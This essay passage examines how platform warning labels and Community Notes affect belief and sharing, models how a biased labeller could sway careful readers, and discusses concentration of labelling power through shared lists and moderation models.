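Experiments on AI images also suggest that people treat a label about a picture as a verdict on the claim it accompanies. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, tested claims paired with either human-made or AI-made images. LeeYouk's summary of the study in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that labels reduced belief in false claims with AI-made images, but participants also became more receptive to false claims with ordinary photographs and more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images.

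Trusting unlabelled pictures is risky because platforms fail to label many fakes. LeeYouk cites an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues in which Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labelled only 61 percent of test uploads carrying standard signals of AI origin. The platforms had labelled 33 percent of the deepfakes that experts identified in sensitive areas.

### How notes change a post's spread on X

The best independent measurement from a live platform is of X's Community Notes, which appear beneath a post only when raters who usually disagree find them helpful. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,078 posts for which someone proposed a note between March and June 2023. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them.

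Popular posts attract more raters, so comparing posts with and without notes would mislead. Slaughter and colleagues instead compared each noted post with a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the average's views, likes, replies and reposts followed the same path as the noted post's until its note appeared. The difference afterwards is the estimated effect of the note. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier, and found no effect in that hour.

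In the 48 hours after a note appeared, a post gained an estimated 46.1 percent fewer reposts and 44.1 percent fewer likes than it would have without the note. Replies fell by 21.9 percent and views by only 13.5 percent. Most of the audience had seen the post before the note appeared, so the losses over its whole life were smaller, at 11.6 percent of reposts and 5.5 percent of views. An average post with a note reached 2.73 million views, against an estimated 2.89 million without it.

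Speed accounts for much of the difference between posts:

| Time from post to note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

In the slowest group, views and replies grew faster than expected after the note, by 13.6 and 27.0 percent, perhaps because the note drew attention to a post that people had forgotten. Slaughter and colleagues caution that these comparisons between groups show associations, since quickly noted posts may differ in other ways. But if speed itself matters even half as much as the table suggests, a platform could favour one side by labelling the other side's posts in the morning and the favoured side's two days later, even while applying the same standard to both and publishing equal totals.

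Notes also changed how posts spread. A post can spread widely, when many people repost it directly from its author, or deeply, through long chains of reposts. Compared with stand-ins that grew by the same amount, noted posts spread just as widely but less deeply. This fits the idea that the author's followers ignore the note while strangers further along the chain heed it.

Those chains could in principle turn a modest effect on each person into a large one. Suppose that each person who sees a post brings in 0.9 new viewers on average. The chain then produces 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 viewers for every one at the start. When X tested notes on randomly chosen users, the notes made individuals 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost a misleading post. If each viewer brought in 30 percent fewer people, 0.63 instead of 0.9, the chain would produce only 2.7 viewers. Views actually fell by far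 less than that, most likely because many people on X get a post directly from its author or from the recommendation system, without any chain.

The notes were associated with 41.8 percent fewer later reposts of left-leaning posts and 55.1 percent fewer of right-leaning ones. If the notes caused this difference, labelling both sides equally would still reduce the sharing of right-leaning posts more. The data cover only English-language posts.

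### When the label also sets the ranking

The notes on X mostly left it to readers to react. A label that feeds the ranking system doesn't depend on readers at all.

Around the 2020 election, Twitter (now X) put warnings on some of Donald Trump's posts and blocked people from replying to, liking or reposting others. *Twitter flagged Donald Trump's tweets with election misinformation* (Sanderson, Brown and colleagues, 2021) found that posts with only a warning spread further than those Twitter had left alone. Posts with blocked engagement spread less on Twitter, but the same messages then appeared more often, and got more attention, on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit. The first result doesn't show that warnings increase a post's spread. Twitter was probably marking the most explosive posts, which would have spread widely anyway, and the study had no stand-in for comparison like the one Slaughter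 and colleagues built. The second result is more informative because it shows a limit on any single company's power. A famous speaker with supporters on several services can get round restrictions on one of them, though few other people can.

On 2 December 2026 Facebook tied reach directly to a label. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook will stop recommending realistic posts in which Meta detects undeclared AI. Users are notified and, to get a post back into recommendations, can declare that they used AI or ask for a review. Those who repeatedly fail to declare it face restrictions on their whole profile or page. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) adds that Instagram has the same rule, that the rule exempts minimally edited and obviously unreal images, and that it is an open question whether Meta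 will enforce it effectively. Meta's earlier guidance required labels on realistic video and audio but not on images.

This is a defensible policy against deception, and telling the author is better than silence. But the detector can mistake a photographer's real picture for a synthetic one, as Google's detector reportedly did with politicians' pictures in October. The photographer can then ask for a review and wait, or regain reach by falsely declaring that the picture used AI. The experiments above suggest that many will make the false declaration, since an AI label reduces belief somewhat but hardly affects sharing. Anyone who lives off their audience has a reason to accept the wrong label, and Meta would then have a record of the author agreeing with the detector.

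The loss of reach depends on where a post's audience comes from. A page that gets 80 percent of its views through recommendations could lose up to 80 percent of its total views, about six times the drop in later views that a note causes on X. Someone posting holiday pictures to friends would lose almost none. The author knows about the penalty, but the people who would otherwise have seen the post don't, because nothing in their feeds shows that it is missing.

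### Whether labels are too weak to amount to control

Someone wary of platform labelling could find most of these figures reassuring because, on this evidence, no platform could change a country's opinions with warning labels. One label on one article moves its accuracy rating by 4 percent of the scale and does not change opinion about the policy. Notes reduce views by about one in eighteen. People who distrust the labeller respond about half as much as everyone else, and some studies find no effect.

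The evidence on hidden changes to reach is thinner and mixed. For *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to remove all reshared posts from the feeds of randomly chosen, consenting Facebook users for three months around the 2020 election. These users saw substantially less political news and ended up knowing less about current events, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Removing reshares affected what people saw and knew far more than a warning label typically does.

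Limiting reach would be enough for many purposes. A company that wanted to bury a report about its own safety record would only need to keep most people from hearing of it, without changing anybody's politics. The averages sceptics cite also describe labels spread across many subjects, while someone using labels to control information would choose the posts and the timing. Still, the figures limit how much harm is plausible. Visible labels could plausibly shift which claims seem respectable and get shared. Demotion could go further and hide a subject from most people, as long as other services and ordinary news don't carry it.

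Nobody has measured the most important case, the effect of labels that lean one way for years. Readers might learn to discount a biased labeller, as people who distrust fact-checkers already partly do, or they might never notice the bias and be influenced a little every day. The survey experiments last a single sitting, so they can't distinguish a small effect that fades by evening from one that accumulates. Slaughter and colleagues could not test whether notes on some posts make the rest of X seem truer, so there is also no estimate of this implied truth effect on a live platform.

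The companies could find out what their labels do. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that platforms routinely run large experiments on their users and typically don't disclose them, while outside researchers can seldom change a ranking or moderation system to see what happens. Shortly before the 2020 election, Rand told Quartz that platforms should evaluate their warnings and publish the results credibly.

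Condom-Tibau and colleagues see a research opportunity in Bluesky, a social network whose software lets outsiders build their own feeds and moderation services. A researcher could give one group of volunteers a left-leaning labelling service and another a right-leaning one, then follow both for a year. The volunteers would have to know that their labels might be slanted, because hiding this would be the same misuse the experiment was meant to study. But knowing it would make them warier than ordinary users.

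## How far a biased labeller could mislead a careful reader

A reader who knows that a labeller is biased can discount its labels, but this protects her only partly. Economists have studied the best case, in which she knows exactly how the labeller decides and draws every inference correctly. Even then, the labeller can influence her considerably, up to a limit that can be calculated.

A careful reader can judge a label with Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to revise a belief given new evidence. The chance that a labelled claim is false equals the number of false claims that are labelled, divided by the number of all labelled claims. To calculate it, she needs to know how common false claims are, and what shares of false and true claims the labeller marks.

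### Labelling too much

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses what investigation to run and must report the result honestly to a judge. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can choose an investigation that leads the judge to convict 60 percent of defendants, even though the judge knows that only 30 percent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

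Now suppose that, instead of a prosecutor, there is a platform that wants people to reject as many claims as possible. Of 1,000 claims, 300 are false. Readers can't tell which, and they reject a claim if they think it is at least 50 percent likely to be false.

1. Without labels, each claim is 30 percent likely to be false, so readers accept all 1,000.
2. The platform announces that it will label every false claim and a random 3 in 7 of the true ones. That makes 300 false claims and 300 true claims with labels.
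3. A labelled claim is therefore 300 ÷ 600 = 50 percent likely to be false, so readers reject all 600.
4. The other 400 claims are all true, and readers accept them.

Readers reject 60 percent of the claims when only 30 percent are false, even though the platform has not lied about its policy and the readers have reasoned correctly.

The platform can't label any more true claims, because with one more, a labelled claim would be 300 ÷ 601 = 49.9 percent likely to be false, and readers would ignore the labels. Labels can change how likely readers think each claim is to be false, but the average of those beliefs has to stay at the original 30 percent. Here, 60 percent of claims at a belief of 50 percent and 40 percent at zero average out to 30 percent. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction. If a share p of claims is false and readers reject a claim when it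 is at least t likely to be false, where t is higher than p, the platform can get them to reject at most a share p ÷ t of claims. When 10 percent of claims are false and t is 50 percent, that is 20 percent. When 30 percent are false and t is 80 percent, it is 37.5 percent.

A platform can influence a careful reader because she makes yes-or-no decisions. If her response rose in exact proportion to her doubts, no labelling policy could change her total response. We should therefore expect a biased labeller to influence decisions such as whether to share or click on a post more than how strongly people believe it on average.

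### Influence through omission

A platform may instead want people to accept as much as possible. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 claims are false. Without labels, readers reject everything, including the 400 true claims. The platform then labels only 200 of the false claims. Of the 800 unlabelled claims, 400 are false and 400 are true, so the chance that an unlabelled claim is false has dropped from 60 to 50 percent, and readers now accept all 800.

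At exactly 50 percent, a reader has no reason to prefer either choice, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she does what the persuader wants. The result doesn't depend on this assumption, because the platform could label 201 false claims and bring the chance that an unlabelled claim is false down to 49.9 percent.

| | Claims rejected | False claims accepted | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
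| **300 of 1,000 claims false** | | | |
| No labels | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Accurate labels on all false claims | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Labels chosen to maximise rejection | 600 | 0 | 300 |
| **600 of 1,000 claims false** | | | |
| No labels | 1,000 | 0 | 400 |
| Accurate labels on all false claims | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Labels chosen to maximise acceptance | 200 | 400 | 0 |

The 400 accepted falsehoods are an example of the implied truth effect, which here comes from correct reasoning about correct labels. Pennycook and colleagues proved a general version before running their experiments. If a reader thinks fact-checkers are right more often than wrong, a warning should lower her belief in a headline and the lack of one should raise it, whatever she believed at the start and however often she thinks fact-checkers look at a headline.

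How much her belief in an unlabelled claim should rise depends on how many false claims carry labels. If the platform labelled only 3 percent of the 600 false claims, the share that user notes covered in Mantzarlis's Instagram sample, an unlabelled claim would still be 59.3 percent likely to be false, and a careful reader would still reject it. A biased labeller therefore has to label many false claims correctly before it can mislead her much by leaving others unlabelled.

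In the experiments by Pennycook and colleagues, "verified" marks removed the effect. The marks also remove it in their model, because a missing mark then means only that nobody has checked the claim. This assumes that the labeller chooses which claims to check without regard to whether they are likely to be true. If it avoids checking the falsehoods that it favours, the unmarked claims contain more falsehoods than an ordinary sample would, and readers who don't know this will trust them too much.

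### What the reader loses

In both examples, readers make as many mistakes with the biased labels as they would without labels, 300 in one and 400 in the other. *A Persuasive Approach to Combating Misinformation* (Hossain, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that a platform's signals can never lower the expected payoff of a user who knows the policy, because she could always ignore them. *Engagement Maximization* (2022) finds that when a platform tries to hold a rational user's attention for as long as possible, she ends up no better off than if she had received no information.

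However, "no worse off" refers only to the number of mistakes the reader makes, with every mistake weighted equally. In the first example, readers stop believing 300 falsehoods but start rejecting 300 truths. The people who posted those truths lose their audience, and the model does not include this loss.

A labeller also needs a good classifier to mislead careful readers, so better detection helps dishonest labellers as well as honest ones. Hossain and colleagues show that a platform with imperfect predictions has fewer ways to influence users, since it can't make them more certain than it is. In the first example, if the classifier sorts 90 percent of true claims and 90 percent of false ones correctly, the most claims the platform can get readers to reject falls from 600 to 560. At 70 percent accuracy it falls to 420, and below that readers would ignore the labels. *Transparent Tagging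 for Strategic Social Nudges on User-Generated Misinformation* (2024) likewise finds that misdetection weakens a platform's ability to influence people through tags.

Hossain and colleagues want to use persuasion against misinformation. They propose that a platform predict how popular and how misleading a draft post will be, and tell the user part of its prediction before she posts. Because many people post to be popular, the platform could discourage misleading posts without censorship by choosing what to reveal. The mathematics is the same as in the prosecutor's case, but the platform has a different aim.

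### Readers who don't know the policy

The limit of 60 percent protects only readers who know how the platform labels claims. If readers instead assume the labels are reliable, the platform could label all 300 false claims and 600 of the 700 true ones, and readers would reject all 900. They would make 600 mistakes, twice as many as with no labels. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if persuasion systematically harms people in the real world, limited rationality may be the reason, but ignorance of the labelling policy could also cause such harm.

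Knowing the platform's average precision wouldn't protect a careful reader. At the 91 percent that Meta reports for Facebook, a platform with 300 correct labels could add about 30 wrong ones, all on true criticisms of its owner.

### A labeller that can't bind itself

The analysis so far assumes that the platform announces a labelling policy and keeps to it. Without that commitment, the platform's influence could collapse. A platform that wants readers to reject claims would rather label any true claim it sees than leave it alone. Readers who foresee this would expect labels on everything, so they would learn nothing from them and reject nothing.

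*Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) shows that, apart from finely balanced special cases, a persuader gains from being able to commit unless one of its best policies involves no randomness. The platform in the first example has to label 3 in 7 true claims at random, so it gains from commitment. A labeller whose best policy was to label every false claim and nothing else would not gain from it.

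Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings where commitment is realistic, such as a rating agency that chooses a scoring procedure for hospitals. Labelling software is similar, because the same classifier and threshold apply to every post until somebody changes them. But readers can't rely on a commitment they can't see, such as an unpublished policy prompt. Publishing and auditing the policy therefore stops the platform from going beyond the limit, but it also gives readers a reason to act on the labels of a platform they know to be biased.

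*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies a sender who lacks full commitment, draws several signals and reveals only the highest-ranked. It proves that the sender can still produce the intended distribution of beliefs if the experiment is designed to allow for this selection. A platform that ran an inconsistent detector several times and published only the most damning result would be selecting in a similar way, though the proof assumes that readers know it does so.

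Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no form of communication gives the sender more than full commitment does. The examples therefore give an upper limit. If readers understand the policy, a platform with the same aim could not get more than 60 percent of the claims rejected, whatever labelling scheme it used. This doesn't show that any platform has come near that limit, or tried to.

### A second labeller

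Suppose a second labeller, independent of the platform, wants readers to accept as many claims as possible. It examines the 600 labelled claims in the first example and publishes proof that 300 are true. Readers now reject only the 300 false ones, and the platform cannot restore their uncertainty.

In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) build their theory on this asymmetry, in which each sender can add to what the others reveal but can't take anything away. A set of beliefs is therefore stable only if no sender would gain by revealing more. They find that adding senders, stopping them from colluding or making their interests differ more never makes the possible outcomes less informative. If some of the senders have directly opposed interests and their payoffs are sufficiently nonlinear in readers' beliefs, as with a yes-or-no decision,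 readers learn the whole truth in the only stable outcome.

The conditions are demanding:

- The labellers must want different things. If the second labeller also wanted rejections, it would have no reason to expose the platform's wrong labels, and readers could go on rejecting 600 claims.
- The second labeller must be able to find out as much as the platform, including about posts that the platform has hidden.
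- Labellers may hold evidence back, but they must be able to prove what they do reveal. A rival that merely asserts the opposite leaves readers with two labels and no way to choose.
- Readers must see what both labellers reveal.

Two companies that buy the same detector, or copy the same list, fail the second condition for every error that they share.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) compared one sender with two competing senders, who revealed information in turn, in a laboratory experiment. The two senders revealed more in total than the single sender, and the receivers earned more. The theory predicted that competition would bring out the full truth, but it did not. Real labellers would also face costs of checking, which the theory sets at zero.

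### A platform that wants engagement

Platforms usually earn money from attention, so few would want readers to reject as much as possible. Candogan and Drakopoulos modelled a more plausible aim in *Optimal Signaling of Content Accuracy* (2020). Their platform knows how inaccurate each post is and recommends whether a user should engage with it. Users enjoy engaging, dislike inaccuracy, and enjoy a post more when their friends engage with it too.

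In a simplified example without friends, posts are spread evenly over inaccuracy scores from 0 to 10. A user gains 3 points of enjoyment from a post and loses 1 for each point of inaccuracy. If she knew every score, she would engage with posts up to an inaccuracy of 3, which is 30 percent of them. If she knew nothing, she would expect an average inaccuracy of 5 and engage with none. The platform can recommend every post up to 6. The recommended posts then have an average inaccuracy of 3, so she just breaks even by following the advice, and she engages with 60 percent of all posts. She would have refused half of those had she known their scores.

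A platform that depends on clicks has a reason to warn people about some posts. According to Chicago Booth's *Did Fake News Swing the Election for Trump?*, an account of the research, clicks in the models fell by more than half without warnings, and to zero when users cared more about accuracy. The platform would therefore choose to label posts, but too leniently for its users' good.

Connections matter because users with many of them gain more from engaging with a post, so they will tolerate a less accurate one. The platform gets the most engagement by warning poorly connected users away from doubtful posts and not warning well-connected users, even though more people see what well-connected users engage with.

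A labeller that wants readers to reject claims can also do better by showing different labels to different readers. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 claims are false. Suppose half the readers reject a claim when they think it is at least 50 percent likely to be false, and the other half only when they think it is at least 80 percent likely. If everyone sees the same labels, the platform can bring about at most 37.5 percent of all possible rejections. If each group sees its own labels and the groups don't compare them, it can reach 48.75 percent.

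Candogan and Drakopoulos find that a platform seeking only to minimise misinformation can do best with the same threshold for everyone. Researchers who could see which labels different users receive might therefore look for warnings that vary with a user's number of connections. That pattern wouldn't prove the platform's motive, because a platform might have other reasons to warn some people more than others, such as protecting children. Candogan and Drakopoulos simulated labelling rather than observing it, using invented labels on a sample of 4,039 Facebook users and the connections between them, and they assumed that the platform already knew how accurate every post was.

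## How concentrated the power to label is

A second labeller protects readers only if it decides independently of the first. The third premise is that few parties decide what to mark, and that outsiders can hardly check them. The number of companies is a poor measure of how many parties decide, because companies that compete for users often share software, lists and rules.

### What concentration of control means

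Three questions show how concentrated control over labels is:

1. How many independent parties decide what to mark?
2. Can someone whose post one party has marked still reach people through another?
3. Can outsiders check the decisions?

Market share doesn't reliably measure how concentrated the power to label is. If ten social networks each have a tenth of the users but all rent the same classifier and use its default settings, no network is dominant, yet an author whose post the classifier wrongly marks as suspicious has nowhere else to go. A single network that runs ten classifiers from ten suppliers avoids this *monoculture* because the classifiers make different mistakes, but one company still decides which labels to act on, and an author it demotes has no other network to turn to.

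Secrecy is also separate from concentration. Ten networks could each apply their own unpublished rules, leaving authors with plenty of alternatives but no way to check any of them. A single list that everybody uses could be open to inspection, even though authors would have no alternative to it.

Companies can also reach the same decision without sharing software, because one follows another. Douek (2020), in *The Rise of Content Cartels*, recalls that the big platforms tolerated the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones until Apple removed his material from iTunes, and then dropped him in quick succession. Mark Zuckerberg made his decision after hearing about Apple's.

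### Companies that supply the models

Up to four kinds of organisation can share a labelling decision: the platform, the company that supplies its model, the keeper of a list that several platforms use, and the body that writes the standard. The platform chooses its thresholds and penalties, but it often buys the rest. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) counts AI developers such as OpenAI and Hive, and outsourcing firms such as Accenture and TaskUs, among the companies that help govern platforms.

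The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-liberties group, worries most about the developers of language models. Its study *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) argues that a developer's early decisions about hate speech or political dissent pass down to every platform that builds on the model. If biased training data led a model to treat pro-Palestinian users as terrorists, for example, a platform using it would silence those users unless it carefully retrained the model. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the fault lay in the original model or in the platform's changes to it. But Wisniak thinks organisations are unlikely to replace their systems entirely with one provider's models in the near to medium term.

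The closure of Perspective shows how a supplier's decision can change moderation on the platforms that depend on it. Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, that scores comments for toxicity. Jigsaw once announced that it was handling 500 million requests a day, SalesTechStar reported. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that the service will end on 31 December 2026, that demand for such a tool has fallen, and that Jigsaw will not help users migrate. Platforms that still rely on Perspective must find a replacement, and some comments will then get a different verdict even if the platforms keep the same rules. At 500 million requests a day, a replacement that agreed with Perspective 95 percent of the time would change 25 million verdicts daily.

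That is a side effect of a product decision. The decision may reduce concentration if Perspective's users switch to several different suppliers, but the platforms had no say in it.

### Lists that many companies share

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a non-profit that technology companies set up in 2017. Its members add hashes of terrorist images, videos and texts to a shared database and compare their users' uploads with it. GIFCT (2025) counted 408,000 distinct items and 33 members at the end of 2024. Seven more companies joined in 2025, including TikTok, Snap, Roblox and Anthropic, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). Meta, Microsoft and YouTube made up the board until the members elected Discord and Twitch to join it for 2026.

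Douek uses the term *content cartels* for arrangements in which platforms jointly remove material or people without adequate oversight. She objected that only GIFCT's members knew what its database contained and who had added each item, and that no independent body could audit an entry. If one platform wrongly classified an image as terrorist content, the others became much more likely to remove it, and the person who posted it would find it harder to trace the mistake or get it corrected.

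An older list shows how far the effects of one wrong entry can spread. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that lists child abuse imagery, mistakenly added an album cover by the rock band Scorpions. Internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia article, which also stopped most British users from editing Wikipedia. Douek notes that this happened with a category that is unusually easy to define. Terrorist propaganda is harder, since journalists and human-rights groups have good reasons to share it.

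GIFCT's members have more freedom than the word "cartel" suggests. GIFCT does not dictate what they do with a match, and they can record disagreement with an entry's label. After a review with researchers from START, a terrorism research consortium, GIFCT promised in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* to improve transparency and accuracy during 2025. Still, GIFCT says only technology companies have access to the database, which excludes officials but also outsiders who might find its mistakes.

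Douek also sees benefits in sharing. One man in Poland ran JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site that supporters of Islamic State had adopted, and he had trouble moderating Arabic. Joining GIFCT gave him a less drastic option than removing everything in Arabic.

Google's Safe Browsing list, which Chrome and Firefox both use, affects nearly anyone who opens a web page. Google compiles the list from automated checks and user feedback, lets other developers use it, and acknowledges that it may flag a safe site by mistake. In October 2025, visitors to the sites of Immich, an open-source program for storing photos on one's own server, began to see a full-page red warning. *Google flags Immich sites as dangerous* (Rasmussen, 2025) gives the Immich team's account.

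The addresses that Google listed were preview sites, where the team tries out changes to its program. Flagging one of them apparently flagged every address under immich.cloud. To request a review, the team had to create a Google account and use Google's console. Google cleared the domain a day or two later, then flagged it again as soon as the team created another preview. Rasmussen's best guess is that Google's software found the new address on GitHub, where the team develops its code, and classified the site as an imitation. It's FOSS reports that the team had to move away from its .cloud addresses.

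Nothing in this account suggests misuse. But a legitimate project still had to reorganise its sites to work around one company's mistake, because switching to another major browser would not have helped its visitors.

Browsers don't always agree, though. In *Possible increase in false positive “Fraudulent Website Warning” detections in Safari (2026)*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one developer reported that Safari blocked his site while Chrome and Google's list didn't flag it. Another developer, in *False positive 'Deceptive Website' warning for personal domain*, concluded that Safari combines lists from Google, Tencent and Apple. If so, any one of the three can get a site blocked. Extra labellers help a speaker only if a mark from one isn't enough to block them. If each list wrongly included 1 safe site in 10,000, independently of the others, a browser that obeyed all three would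 block about 3 in 10,000.

Safe Browsing and GIFCT concentrate control in different ways. Google alone decides which sites go on the Safe Browsing list, and several browsers show its label, but anyone can check whether a site is listed. Dozens of companies can add to GIFCT's database, and each decides what to do about a match, but outsiders can't search the database.

### Who writes the standard

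A common standard can influence many platforms without anyone noticing. GIFCT says the rules for what may enter its database rest on "broad consensus amongst members", with outside advice. Moderation models can also come with another organisation's standard built in. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes how Meta's Llama Guard 3 applies 14 hazard categories drawn from MLCommons, a body whose working group includes companies, academics and civil society. A platform that installs the model without adjusting it adopts those categories, even if its own published rules differ.

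The MLCommons categories are public, which makes mistakes easier to prove than they would be with unpublished rules. They define hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people for personal characteristics such as race. Chance and Chang could therefore show that Llama Guard 3 misapplied its own rule when it marked posts in which people affectionately used a slur for their own community.

### When every platform makes the same mistake

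Suppose five platforms each wrongly label 5 percent of acceptable posts as suspicious. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five mislabel a given acceptable post is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If all five use the same system in the same way, the chance is 1 in 20.

Real systems probably lie in between. In the middle row of the table, one wrong mark in five comes from a weakness that all the systems share, such as poor accuracy on some dialect, and the rest are independent.

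| For every million acceptable posts | Marked on at least one platform | Marked on all five | Wrong marks in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 226,000 | 0.3 | 250,000 |
| One error in five common to all systems | 194,000 | 10,000 | 250,000 |
| One shared system | 50,000 | 50,000 | 250,000 |

The total number of wrong marks is the same in every row, so each platform could truthfully report the same error rate. But independent systems cause many authors a small setback, while a shared system causes a few authors to lose every outlet. The middle row shows that buying from different suppliers isn't enough to prevent this, because even a modest common weakness raises the chance of a mark on all five platforms from 3 in 10 million to 1 in 100.

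With a shared system, one correction clears a post everywhere, as happened briefly for Immich, and most authors are unaffected. A shared system may still be worse than separate ones, because of an argument the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman make in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. They hold that an arbitrary decision by one organisation is not usually a serious wrong, since the person can try elsewhere. It becomes a serious wrong when the same algorithm, or several built on the same data, shuts the person out of a broad range of opportunities.

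In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that monoculture can also make hiring decisions worse on average. In an invented example, one strong applicant and two weak ones apply to two firms, which hire one person each, in random order. Each firm's own recruiters rank the strong applicant first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and last 20 percent. A program that both firms could buy ranks the strong applicant first 72 percent of the time, second 10 percent and last 18 percent. Each firm is more likely to get the strong applicant if it uses the program, whether or not the other firm does.

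If two firms each hire one of three applicants using the same program, they miss the strong applicant only when the program ranks that person last, so they succeed 82 percent of the time. If both use their own recruiters instead, the firm that goes first succeeds 60 percent of the time. When it fails, the other firm's recruiters independently assess the two remaining applicants and choose the strong one 70 percent of the time. Together the firms succeed 88 percent of the time, even though their recruiters are less accurate than the program. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under two general conditions, there is always some program that is more accurate than the recruiters but leads to worse hiring overall when both firms use it, however good the recruiters are.

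The result doesn't carry over directly to labels, because platforms don't compete for a limited supply of posts. The effect may also be smaller than the result suggests. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much value a hiring market can lose in this way and concludes that the phenomenon does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But both papers measure the total value of everyone hired, which wouldn't show whether every firm rejects the same small group of people. That is the more relevant danger for labelling.

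### How much moderation models differ

Having several suppliers of moderation models would make no difference if the models all behaved alike. Chance and Chang tested whether they do, using 300 social media posts that each contained one of three slurs reclaimed by the people they target. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and the majority considered the slur reclaimed in about 59 percent of the posts. Chance and Chang ran four models built for moderation and four general ones, with Perspective for comparison.

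WildGuard, a moderation model, marked every reclaimed post as harmful, while other models let many through. Purpose-built models were no more likely to do well than general ones. Chance and Chang conclude that what happens to a reclaimed post depends less on stated policy than on "which vendor a platform happens to have integrated".

None of the systems was reliable. Their agreement with the community's judgement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Platforms also could not correct Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard through the prompt. Google's ShieldGemma does include its rule in the prompt. It improved when Chance and Chang added that reclaimed language was not a violation, but only because it became more lenient with every post, including hateful ones.

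The test shows that different systems can disagree widely about the same material, but it has limits. WildGuard is meant mainly for conversations with chatbots, several of the models are small or old, and 300 posts with slurs are weak evidence of how the systems would label misleading claims.

But all of them did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. The table's middle row is therefore closer to the truth than the first for speakers in these communities. Suppliers make different mistakes about most people, but their mistakes are similar when they all handle a group's language poorly.

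### Whether variety protects speakers

Chance and Chang treat the differences between systems as a failure because people can fairly expect consistent treatment. Creel and Hellman's argument suggests that inconsistency is the lesser evil if a person who fails with one system can succeed with another. Whether a speaker can do so depends on where their audience is.

Suppose an author has 100,000 followers, 80,000 on one platform and 5,000 on each of four others. If each platform has a 1 in 20 chance of marking her post and their systems work independently, the chance that all five mark it is 3 in 10 million. But independence doesn't reduce the 1 in 20 chance that the largest platform marks it, and if that platform also hides it, she loses four-fifths of her audience.

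Rule-breakers also benefit when platforms use different systems. If five platforms have independent systems that each catch 90 percent of harmful posts, 41 percent of those posts will stay up on at least one platform, compared with 10 percent if all five share a system of the same quality. Determined rule-breakers will find the platform that misses their posts. Douek describes supporters of Islamic State moving from Telegram to Riot and then to the smaller TamTam as each service cracked down.

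The case for variety among labellers is strongest where reasonable people disagree about what deserves a label. Few people would want an easy way to find a second opinion on a page that steals passwords, but many would want one for a disputed claim about a vaccine. Douek warns that companies are most tempted to make uniform decisions in these contested cases, because acting together spreads the blame.

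### Opinion power

Natali Helberger, of the University of Amsterdam, argues in *The Political Power of Platforms* (2020) that the largest platforms hold *opinion power*, of which labelling is only one part. The term, translated from one used by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, means the ability of media to influence how individuals and the public form opinions. German law treats the concentration of this power as a danger to democracy even without proof of abuse.

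She adds the concept of *systemic opinion power*, the power to make other institutions dependent. Newspapers need platforms to reach readers, and parties and governments need them to reach voters, so the people whose job is to scrutinise a platform may depend on it for their audience. She therefore concludes that laws making platforms responsible for policing speech also strengthen their power to govern it. On that view, a legal duty to label misinformation would increase the power it was meant to limit.

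One argument against the concern about concentration is that people have far more outlets than in the broadcast era, when a few channels and newspapers decided what the public heard. Helberger acknowledges that the internet greatly increased individuals' power to shape public life. The Kofi Annan Foundation (2019), however, considers the power of Google and Facebook different in kind from that of newspaper monopolies and television networks, and says nothing like it existed before the internet.

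The availability of other outlets is a good reply to the claim that platforms can keep a fact from anyone who looks for it. It is a weaker reply to concerns about demotion, because an author can publish on a hundred sites and still not reach the readers who would have seen the post in a feed. The outlets are also not all independent of one another. If Immich had opened fifty websites, most visitors would still have reached them through browsers that check Google's list of unsafe sites.

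The number of alternatives to a platform also differs between countries. *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority*, a law review article, contrasts Myanmar with China. Users in Myanmar had few other sources, and Facebook strongly influenced what people took to be true. In China, political power keeps such influence weak. An American who distrusts Facebook's labels can turn to dozens of news organisations, so a finding that labels have modest effects in the United States may understate their potential effects elsewhere.

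Helberger doubts that competition law can solve the problem, because its tools are only partly suited to dealing with opinion power. She would rather create counter-powers, spread control over the algorithms and require new forms of transparency. The layers described above support her doubt. Splitting a large platform into five companies would produce five independent labellers only if they stopped renting the same model and checking posts against the same list.

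## Misuse by companies, and how to tell it from error

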